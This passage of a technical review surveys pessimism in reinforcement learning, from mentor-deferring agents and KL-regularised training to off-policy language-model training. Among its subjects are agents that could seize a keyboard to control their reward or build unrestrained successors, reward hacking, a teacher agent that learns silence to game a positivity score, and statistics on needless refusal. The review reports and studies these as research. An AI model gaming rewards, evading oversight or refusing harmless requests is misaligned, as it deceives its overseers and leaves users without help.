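One solution is to learn from cautious estimates but choose what to try with optimistic ones. In the example above, using the higher of the two estimates would add 2.8 to the unfamiliar action's value and make the learner more likely to test it. Nakamoto and colleagues tested O3F, a method of this general kind that is deliberately optimistic when it collects data online. Its average score over ten tasks rose only from 44 to 45, and the results varied widely. In one medium-sized maze the score rose from 89 to 99, but in a large one it fell from 68 to 1.

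A newer approach lets the learner choose between cautious and optimistic policies. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HiP3, which builds a world model from the record and then trains a pool of policies. Some aim for the highest predicted reward, and others keep to situations where the model is reliable. Once the learner is online, a selection rule picks a policy at each step based on the current state, the rewards each policy has earned and how uncertain its prospects are.

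In a first experiment, the most cautious policy did best when the online task matched the record, and the most optimistic one did best when the task had changed. An engineer who had to fix the level of pessimism in advance would need to know whether the task would change. The full system was then tested on 12 combinations of simulated bodies and records.

| Method | Same task as in the record | Changed gravity, friction, noise and rewards |
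|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| Calibrated Q-learning | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| MBPO, with no offline training | 71.9 | 59.4 |

Calibrated Q-learning did worse on average than MBPO, which learns a model of the world and started without offline training, so offline training isn't always an advantage. HiP3's performance still dropped at the start of online training. It also used trial runs in the new task to choose which policies to keep in the pool. Choosing them from the record alone reduced its average only from 82.1 to 78.4 on the four changed tasks where both versions were compared.

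Other current systems still rely on a hand-chosen setting. *QPILOTS* (2026) sets the critic's pessimism to 0.5 on most OGBench tasks but to 0 in the humanoid mazes.

### Uneven pessimism

In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount when a learner faces new situations. In their example, a two-jointed arm has to reach the centre of a circle. The learner trains with the arm mounted at four points around the circle, then has to work with it mounted at any other point. Rotating the whole setup doesn't change which movements are best, so a good learner should treat all the positions alike.

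They prove that a network trained on values that are far too low can still act optimally in the new positions, as long as the values are equally low in matching positions and the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also construct cases where mild but uneven pessimism leads to worse choices than extreme but even pessimism. A record can easily cause this unevenness, for example by having many attempts from one side of the circle and few from another.

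The proofs assume an infinitely wide network that already acts optimally in the training positions and learns from values supplied to it. In tests with ordinary networks, performance stayed close to optimal under uniform pessimism of ten times the highest possible total reward, but it worsened as uneven pessimism increased. The amount of pessimism therefore matters when its pattern is wrong, and in CQL that pattern comes from the record. For the arm, the most effective remedy was to train the policy to respond the same way to rotated copies of each situation.

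Similarly, in the one-state formula, subtracting 10 from both Ledge and Detour doesn't change the learner's choice, but subtracting 3 from Ledge alone makes it take the worse path. Buckman and colleagues make the same point about subtracting a constant from every policy's value. An equal subtraction is harmless only while the estimates stay fixed. In the example with actions worth 10 and 5, both estimates were too low by 8, and the learner still switched to the worse action as soon as it tried it.

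## A pessimistic agent that hands over to a mentor

In most of the cases so far, caution that outlasted its cause reduced the learner's reward without protecting it from anything. When a single mistake could do permanent harm, a designer may want caution that lasts. The designer can ban harmful outcomes that are easy to describe, but in a complicated environment nobody can describe them all in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that is very unlikely to cause kinds of event that have never happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. A mentor, such as a human operator, sometimes acts in its place, and the agent relies on the mentor to try new things.

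### How the agent chooses

The agent doesn't store value estimates. It works out the consequences of each policy from world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far and the next action. It starts with a prior probability for each world-model and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain probability from those that didn't. At every step, the agent does the following:

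1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It estimates what the mentor might earn instead, by drawing one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities. If this estimate beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor takes the next action. The mentor also takes over if the pessimistic value is 0.

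A higher β brings less probable models into the comparison. Extra models can lower a policy's worst case but never raise it, so the agent becomes more pessimistic. (Gaskett's β was a weight on the learner's own worst next action, whereas this one concerns how the world works.)

### An example with three world-models

Suppose an agent chooses between Detour and Ledge at every step, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. It has three world-models, and A is the true one.

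| World-model | Probability | Value of always taking Detour | Value of always taking Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ledge is sound | 60% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B: the ledge path is slow | 30% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C: the ledge collapses and all later rewards are 0 | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.5, the agent considers only A and takes Ledge. With β = 0.85, it also considers B. It could try Ledge once and go back to Detour if the reward was only 0.2, but under B that plan is worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47, so it takes Detour. With β = 0.95, it considers all three models, and any plan that includes Ledge risks losing all later rewards.

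Taking Detour a thousand times doesn't change this, because all three models predict a reward of 0.5 every time. Their probabilities stay at 60%, 30% and 10%.

Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to be one who always takes Ledge or one who always takes Detour. The mentor looks better than the agent's own plan only if the agent draws world-model A and the mentor who takes Ledge, which happens 30% of the time. The mentor's advantage is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the random margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the advantage exceeds it 15% of the time. The agent therefore defers on 4.5% of steps, and the first deferral comes after about 22 steps on average.

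If the mentor then takes Ledge and receives 0.8, that reward rules out B and C. The agent takes Ledge from then on and has no reason to defer again. The world-models don't depend on who chose an action, so the agent learns as much from the mentor's crossing as from one of its own, as would a learner that watches another agent.

If the mentor takes Detour instead, the agent concludes that the mentor always does so. It never defers again and never tries Ledge, so it loses 0.3 per step. The agent would still defer sometimes even if the mentor rarely took Ledge. If it knew that the mentor took Ledge one time in ten, it would defer on 0.9% of steps, and the mentor would cross the ledge after about 1,100 steps on average.

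### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Cohen and Hutter's performance results require that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among the agent's guesses about the mentor, and that the real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. A reward of 0 is therefore a hypothetical worst case that the agent never sees. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same point, and the probability of deferring goes to 0.

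The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses by coin toss between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's world-models must include every model that a computer can run within related limits. If E has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it before the mentor does is at least

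$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,p}$$

where p is the prior probability of the true world-model. To define c, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The twin's prior probability is c times that of the true model. In the three-model example, C is the twin of A for the event of taking Ledge, so c is 1/6.

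The proof has three steps:

1. Until E happens, the twin and the true model make the same predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so the twin's probability stays at c times that of the true model.
2. While the twin is among the models that the agent considers, any policy that causes E at the next step has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent picks something else, or defers if every policy has a value of 0.
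3. The twin could drop out only if its probability fell to 1 − β or below, so that of the true model would have to fall to (1 − β)/c. Unlucky observations can lower the true model's probability, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of where it started is at most 1/k. Setting k = cp/(1 − β) gives the bound.

This is why the agent stays cautious even when it rarely defers. The models it considers become accurate about the actions it takes, so the mentor stops looking much better and the agent defers less. But the models can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The twin is as plausible relative to the true model after a million ordinary days as it was on the first, because only E can refute it and the agent leaves E to the mentor.

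The guarantee can require an extremely high β. If p and c are both 1/1,000, keeping the risk to 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which gives the true model time to gain probability. If this raised p to 1/2, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

The theorem also covers only actions that cause E immediately. The designer could count "taking an action that will probably cause a disaster in ten years" as an event, but recognising it might take more computation than the theorem allows.

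### Objections and replies

Nobody can run this agent on realistic problems, because it would have to update a vast number of world-models and plan against all the plausible ones. In an online post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second program that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. He warns that an approximation might not keep the safety guarantee.

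Using fewer models makes computation easier, but the true model might then be missing. In the example, an agent with only A and B would ignore the possibility of collapse, however high β was. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by letting the agent consider every computable model. This makes it a mild assumption that the true model is included, but the computation becomes infeasible.

A narrow mentor also limits what the agent tries. The agent can use familiar actions more consistently than the mentor does, as with the coin toss, but it won't discover anything that requires an unprecedented action. The mentor must be safe as well as adventurous, since the theorem doesn't cover harm that the mentor causes.

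Worst-case reasoning may be too cautious, as it was in Gaskett's tests. An agent that averaged over the three models would value Ledge at 0.62 and try it immediately, accepting a 10% risk of losing everything. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) favours this kind of averaging for learning from fixed records because it is less pessimistic than worst-case reasoning. Cohen acknowledges that an agent with a safe β might need many observations before it acted and might never become much better than a human.

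He expects a much lower β to be enough in some important cases. Suppose an agent has two explanations of its rewards. One is that it earns them by satisfying its operators, and the other is that it earns them whenever certain keys are pressed on a keyboard. Under the second explanation, seizing the keyboard would be the best plan. If the agent considers both explanations, that plan has a low pessimistic value because it would probably displease the operators. Cohen and Hutter argue this informally and do not prove it.

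Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticise the performance guarantee for ignoring earlier errors. An agent that has already ruined its prospects still counts as matching the mentor, because the mentor could do no better from that point. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the start. Their agent starts with a policy that works when mistakes are harmless. Before taking the action this policy chooses, the agent looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if there isn't one. They prove that both the shortfall in reward and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps.

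This agent doesn't need to consider every computable world, but it does need a measure of similarity under which an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. The number of requests also depends heavily on n, the number of quantities that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for T steps is

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

For a million steps, this is about 32,000 requests when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. An agent with no mentor has even less information. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies such an agent, which can only act or abstain. He proves that if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would help.

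### A simpler agent with more to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a similarly cautious agent that averages over its world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, for some large L. An agent used to good rewards is therefore wary of anything new, which could improve its rewards only a little but might, according to its models, bring −L.

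It hands over to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 99, a 2% chance of receiving −99 forever is enough, since even with the best possible reward otherwise, the average is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. The expected number of these handovers is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

over the agent's whole life. This comes to about 6,800 steps if γ is 0.9 and p is 1/1,000.

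A mentor also takes over at random for exploration. The probability that this starts at step t is 1/∛t, and later periods last longer. With γ = 0.9, mentors would still control about 19% of steps around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth. This exploration lets Ebtekar and Cohen bound how fast the agent's shortfall against the best of several mentors accumulates, whereas the 2020 results give no such rate. The comparison still starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so Plaut and colleagues' criticism applies here too.

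If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a new event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. With a larger L, one demonstration may not be enough. At 100 times the required value, the agent can't cause the event until mentors have caused it at least nine times.

The agent still can't be computed, and it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

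### Staying close to an imitation of humans

Developers of language models commonly use a different safeguard. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further for reward while penalising departures from the base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an output to the base model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs. If humans would almost never do something harmful, a trained model that stays close to a model of humans should rarely do it either.

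*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why limiting a reward-seeking agent's KL divergence from an imitator of people can fail to keep the agent behaving as people would. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to behaviour they would never choose, and the agent can exploit this. If the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,000 to "from now on, always stay silent", an agent that always stays silent has a total KL divergence of at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, however long the silence lasts.

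Their proof again gives every model of the humans a twin that behaves identically until some new event and then pursues reward whatever the consequences. Past behaviour can't refute the twin, so the imitator has to give it some probability. Such a possibility makes Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious, but it allows this agent to misbehave. The KL penalty for switching depends on how simple the event and the reward are. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and it does so extremely slowly.

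One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence from the base model came at the start of the conversation. With a budget of 10, the agent moved towards this behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over those of the budget-20 agent 89% of the time.

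A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the base model would produce with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student in this way. The experiment doesn't show that reward-seeking behaviour is usually simple, so it doesn't test every step of the theory. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports another failure of this safeguard. In reasoning models, more conservative training on fixed data increased reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways, once the models continued training online.

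Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives Ledge a probability of 60% and Detour 40%, while another gives Ledge 0% and Detour 100%. The imitator then gives Ledge 0% and Detour 40%, and asks for help with the remaining 60% probability. If the true model of the human is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the human would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the human. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, but like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it cannot be computed exactly.

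### Versions that can run

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to a small number of existing models. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and checks how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models the user expects to be safe. With three models and s = 2, an output with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.4% has a 50% chance of acceptance. If two of the models would never produce the output, the algorithm always rejects it.

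After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. The risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are or define harm. But even harmless language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer, and if so, the algorithm often abstains.

Other methods apply pessimism to estimates of reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several language models on human preferences and scores each answer by the lowest reward that any of them implies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers in systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. It proves that this helps in a simplified setting.

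A group of trained models may still fail to predict the most important danger. Training favours models that fit the data, and no data support the prediction that the ledge will collapse the first time anyone steps on it. Ten networks trained on safe detours could all fail to predict the collapse, and the lowest of their ten estimates would then give no protection. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such groups where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

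## Language models trained on text they did not just write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model's probabilities for that token are its policy.

Developers train a base model further on selected text. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models wrote that text, and the model learns to reproduce it, as in behaviour cloning. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developers replace them with new answers after each update. Large training runs often fall between the two. Writing long answers is slow, so some machines write while others train, and the answers come from an older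 version of the model. Zhao and colleagues count these older answers as off-policy.

Researchers who train language models define on-policy and off-policy learning by where the text comes from, since most of their methods have no Q(s,a). In the widely used GRPO algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, without estimating the value of individual tokens.

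### Training on old answers

Strictly on-policy training is rare. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell et al., 2026) explains that the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* shows that methods like GRPO can also be derived without assuming that the current model wrote the data.

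The usual correction is an importance weight, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 1% to 5% gets a weight of 5, while one that has gone from 50% to 55% gets 1.1. A few tokens can therefore dominate an update, so developers have to limit the weights.

Ritter and colleagues' method, OAPL, does not use importance weights. It beat GRPO on three sets of competition mathematics problems, although its training answers came from a model up to 50 updates old and GRPO's came from one at most one update old. In a programming test with a lag of about 400 updates, OAPL matched a GRPO-trained model while using about 200,000 training answers instead of 650,000.

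### Why the learned policy is more conservative

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, worked out which policy such methods aim for. For each answer y that the old model wrote to prompt x, the objective is

$$A\,\ln \pi(y\mid x)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

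where A is the answer's advantage, π the model in training and π_old the model that wrote the answer. The first term makes good answers more likely, and the second penalises any change in an answer's probability. (This β sets the strength of that penalty and has nothing to do with Gaskett's β or Cohen and Hutter's.)

The methods' original derivation gives a different target, found by multiplying each answer's probability under the old model by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the old model is right 10% of the time, a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.1. Before rescaling, the probability of each right answer is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the nominal target is right 99.96% of the time.

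Sakhi and colleagues show that the objective generally leads somewhere else. If ρ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the best policy satisfies

$$\ln \rho + \tau\rho = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. At τ = 0, this is the nominal target. If τ is positive, the term τρ grows along with ρ, so a large increase in probability takes a much larger advantage. If τ is negative, the target is even more aggressive than the nominal one, and small errors in the advantages can change it a lot.

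The sign of τ depends on what the method subtracts from the rewards. Adding the same number to every advantage makes no difference on average in ordinary on-policy training, but it does with old answers, because making all of them more likely moves the model back towards the policy that wrote them. To restrain the model in this way, Sakhi and colleagues set the advantage to the reward minus the group's average, plus β, and prove that τ is then at least 1. In the example, with groups of four answers, the target is right 47% of the time instead of 99.96%.

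OAPL subtracts a different quantity, β ln(average of e^(r/β)). In a group with one right answer out of four and β = 0.01, the right answer's advantage is 0.014 and each wrong one's is −0.986, so nearly all of the update goes toward making the wrong answers less likely. With the new rule, the advantages are 0.76 and −0.24. Sakhi and colleagues prove that OAPL's formula generally makes τ negative when groups are finite. In practice, OAPL avoids the problem by using a larger β in this formula than in the penalty, which brings the subtracted quantity close to the group's average.

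### What "pessimistic" means here

A pessimistic method in this sense raises the probability of its best-scoring answers less than the nominal target would, but it doesn't assume those answers are worth less than their scores. The new rule makes the policy more conservative by adding β to every advantage, whereas adding the same amount to every Q(s,a) would not change a greedy learner's choice.

This caution also fades during training, because a newer model regularly replaces the old one. In the example, if the model reached its target of 47% and then wrote the next set of answers, the next target would be about 96%. By contrast, a β-pessimistic learner's estimate for Ledge stays at −6.95 no matter how often the learner crosses safely.

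The target also doesn't have to be very conservative. With β = 0.01, both the nominal target and the new one are right more than 99% of the time in this example. If the new rule still helps at that setting, it is probably because it balances its upward and downward pushes better, not because its target is more conservative.

Sakhi and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with four answers per prompt. They measured accuracy on four other sets of problems, along with entropy, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. With a lag of 32 updates, the new rule was stable for β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL's entropy collapsed and its accuracy fell at small β. The new rule reached higher accuracy than OAPL at lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, and OAPL became unstable as the lag increased.

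The comparison used the same β in both parts of OAPL, so it left out the adjustment that, according to the theory, makes OAPL stable. Ritter and colleagues set the two values separately and saw no collapse at lags of 50 and 100. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the analysis of the formula than for replacing OAPL as people use it.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

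The clearest comparison between training on a model's own text and training on other people's text looks at how much the model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with little loss of earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning caused much more loss for the same improvement.

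The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. That distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, a network classified a digit as odd or even by answering with any digit of the same kind. For a picture of a 4, reinforcement learning can reward the network for its existing answer, "4". Supervised labels might require "0", which is equally correct but forces a larger change.

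Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it penalises wrong answers. They compared four methods on the science questions, two using the model's own fresh answers and two using fixed data. One method in each pair penalised wrong answers. Both methods that used fresh answers forgot less, so the difference came from the source of the answers rather than the penalties.

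But text from elsewhere isn't harmful in itself. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They did not study training on a model's own older answers, so their results don't show how much forgetting asynchronous training causes.

Text a model wrote earlier can be worse training data than text it has just written. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to give shorter answers by keeping only correct answers below a length limit. When the models kept writing new answers during training, their answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. When they trained on a fixed set of their own answers, collected in the same way, their answers became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

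The evidence is less clear on which kind of training generalises better. Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning carried over to new problems better than supervised fine-tuning. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) notes that off-policy methods are simpler and need less data but often perform worse. However, the off-policy method OAPL performed better than GRPO on new mathematics problems. The quality of the update rule seems to matter at least as much as the age of the answers used for training.

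### Needless refusal

Safety training can make a language model too cautious in a more familiar sense, so that it refuses harmless requests. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of safety training on five models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters:

- SafeChain fine-tunes the model on safe answers from a larger model.
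- ThinkSafe has the model write answers to harmful requests under an instruction to refuse, then fine-tunes it on those that pass a safety filter, along with its ordinary answers to harmless requests.
- OPSA, their own method, has the model write fresh answers without any instruction. A frozen copy of the model receives an instruction to be safe or helpful, depending on the request, and the model learns to match the copy's probabilities for each token.

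The table averages their results over the five models.

| Training | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

Models trained with OPSA were safer than those trained with ThinkSafe and refused fewer harmless requests on average, but on one model needless refusals rose from 4.6% to 11.9%. OPSA-trained models also refused far more harmless requests than the untrained models. SafeChain, the only method that used another model's text, caused the fewest needless refusals but left the models much more likely to give harmful answers.

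These results don't show that fresh answers alone reduce unwanted caution, because OPSA also gets feedback on every token and a special instruction for harmless requests, either of which could account for the difference. Some of OPSA's safety carried over to attacks that weren't in the training data. Its average attack success rate was lower than ThinkSafe's in 13 of 20 combinations of models and attacks. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better than supervised fine-tuning, whose benefits depended heavily on the dataset.

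### A teacher that scores the student's own text

OPSA is an example of on-policy distillation, which combines a learner's own experience with another model's judgement. The student model writes an answer, and training then compares the student's and the teacher's probabilities at each token, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The student therefore gets guidance in situations its own mistakes lead to, which a fixed set of the teacher's answers might never cover. Developers already use the method in working products such as KAT-Coder-V2, which combines five specialised programming models into one, according to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026).

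The standard version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where π_S is the student's policy and π_T the teacher's. The average runs only over what the student writes, so, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, there is little direct penalty for missing answers that the teacher would give and the student never tries. If the teacher solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half, a student that always writes algebra may get almost no push towards geometry. The most common implementation makes this worse, because it looks only at the tokens the student picked.

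Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that standard on-policy distillation reduces variety. They added a second term that averages over the teacher's choices at tokens where the teacher was uncertain. Across three small models, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

### Answers the model stops writing

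Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of a model's answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. Old data aren't the only cause, since *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports the same decline under GRPO and also examines a strictly on-policy version.

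In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) attribute the narrowing to the objective, which rewards a correct answer regardless of how many other correct answers the model can give. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time. Algebra appears in twelve times as many samples, so it is reinforced twelve times as often, and the gap widens. If geometry's share falls to 0.1%, a group of eight answers includes a geometry solution only 0.8% of the time.

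Even if the model tries geometry and succeeds, it may not become more likely to use it again. If the other seven answers are correct algebra, all eight earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. This differs from the hot stove effect, where one good result would raise a low estimate, because the model has a low probability of using geometry but no estimate of its value to correct.

Lochab and colleagues confirmed the process in a small simulation with three correct answers. The policy settled on whichever answer was most probable at the start, and when all three started equally probable, it settled on one at random. Their method reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rare. On a set of competition problems, it raised the share solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. But the model still has to write a rare answer before the method can reinforce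 it.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a related argument about the baseline that the method subtracts from rewards. Repeated updates can push the probability of the better answer towards 100%, however small its advantage in reward. If the two answers earn 1 and 0.5, the proposed alternative stops at about 62%. It kept a small model from settling on one strategy in a repeated game, but its results varied between runs. A commenter instead attributed the collapse to insufficient exploration, citing the GLIE conditions. The original author later came to doubt that training on human feedback causes most of the narrowing in language models.

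Making a model's choices more random does not always reverse narrowing. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, an ordinary one and one with extra reinforcement learning. More randomness improved the ordinary version's results over several attempts but worsened the other version's.

Too much supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to learn from its own answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that was right only 2% of the time. If it answered each problem eight times, about 85% of these groups would contain no correct answer and give it nothing to learn from. The model could still solve most of the same problems given many attempts, so it had mostly kept the ability to write correct solutions but had become less likely to do so. A second model in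 the study never got stuck in this way.

Narrowing isn't inevitable. In Ritter and colleagues' mathematics experiments, entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL, yet both methods increased the share of problems solved at least once in up to 256 attempts.

Training on text from another source can bring back an answer that the model no longer writes. Zhao and colleagues note that off-policy learning can teach a model behaviour that it wouldn't reliably produce by itself. Training on a few geometry solutions written by someone else would make the model more likely to use geometry, even if it had stopped using it, much as watching a walker cross the ledge helps a learner that always takes Detour.

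### Training at one temperature and answering at another

Developers control how random a model's choices are with a setting called temperature, T. The model gives each possible next token a score, divides the scores by T and converts the results into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at T = 1, lowering T to 0.6 changes them to about 80% and 20%. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls sampling with a temperature the most basic form of exploration in language-model training.

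Training a model at a high temperature and then answering at a lower one seems similar to reducing a SARSA learner's exploration rate after training. The rewards during training reflect the model's random token choices, just as SARSA's values reflect steps off the ledge. Suppose a careful proof takes 40 steps and the model slips on 1% of steps during training, so the proof succeeds 67% of the time. Training then favours a cruder method that works 80% of the time. If a lower temperature reduced the slips to 0.1%, the careful proof would succeed 96% of the time. But training would already have made the cruder method more likely, and the lower temperature would make the model choose it even more often.

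There is evidence for parts of this account. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions. Six lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, so random choices can lead to many more wrong answers. The other seven lost at most 10 points. Deployed models usually run at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, where the effect may be smaller.

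Experiments with the training temperature don't show the excess caution that the comparison predicts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a model on programming problems at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Training was more stable at the lower temperatures, but the results were worse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that higher temperatures worked better, both early and late in training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the model explored too little at 0.6 and too much at 1.0. These experiments measured overall performance, so they could have missed a model that avoided delicate methods while improving in other ways.

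The link to switching exploration off is therefore still an analogy. A direct test would be to train copies of one model at different temperatures, have them all answer at the same low temperature, and count how often each chooses a method that is reliable only when the model makes few random mistakes.
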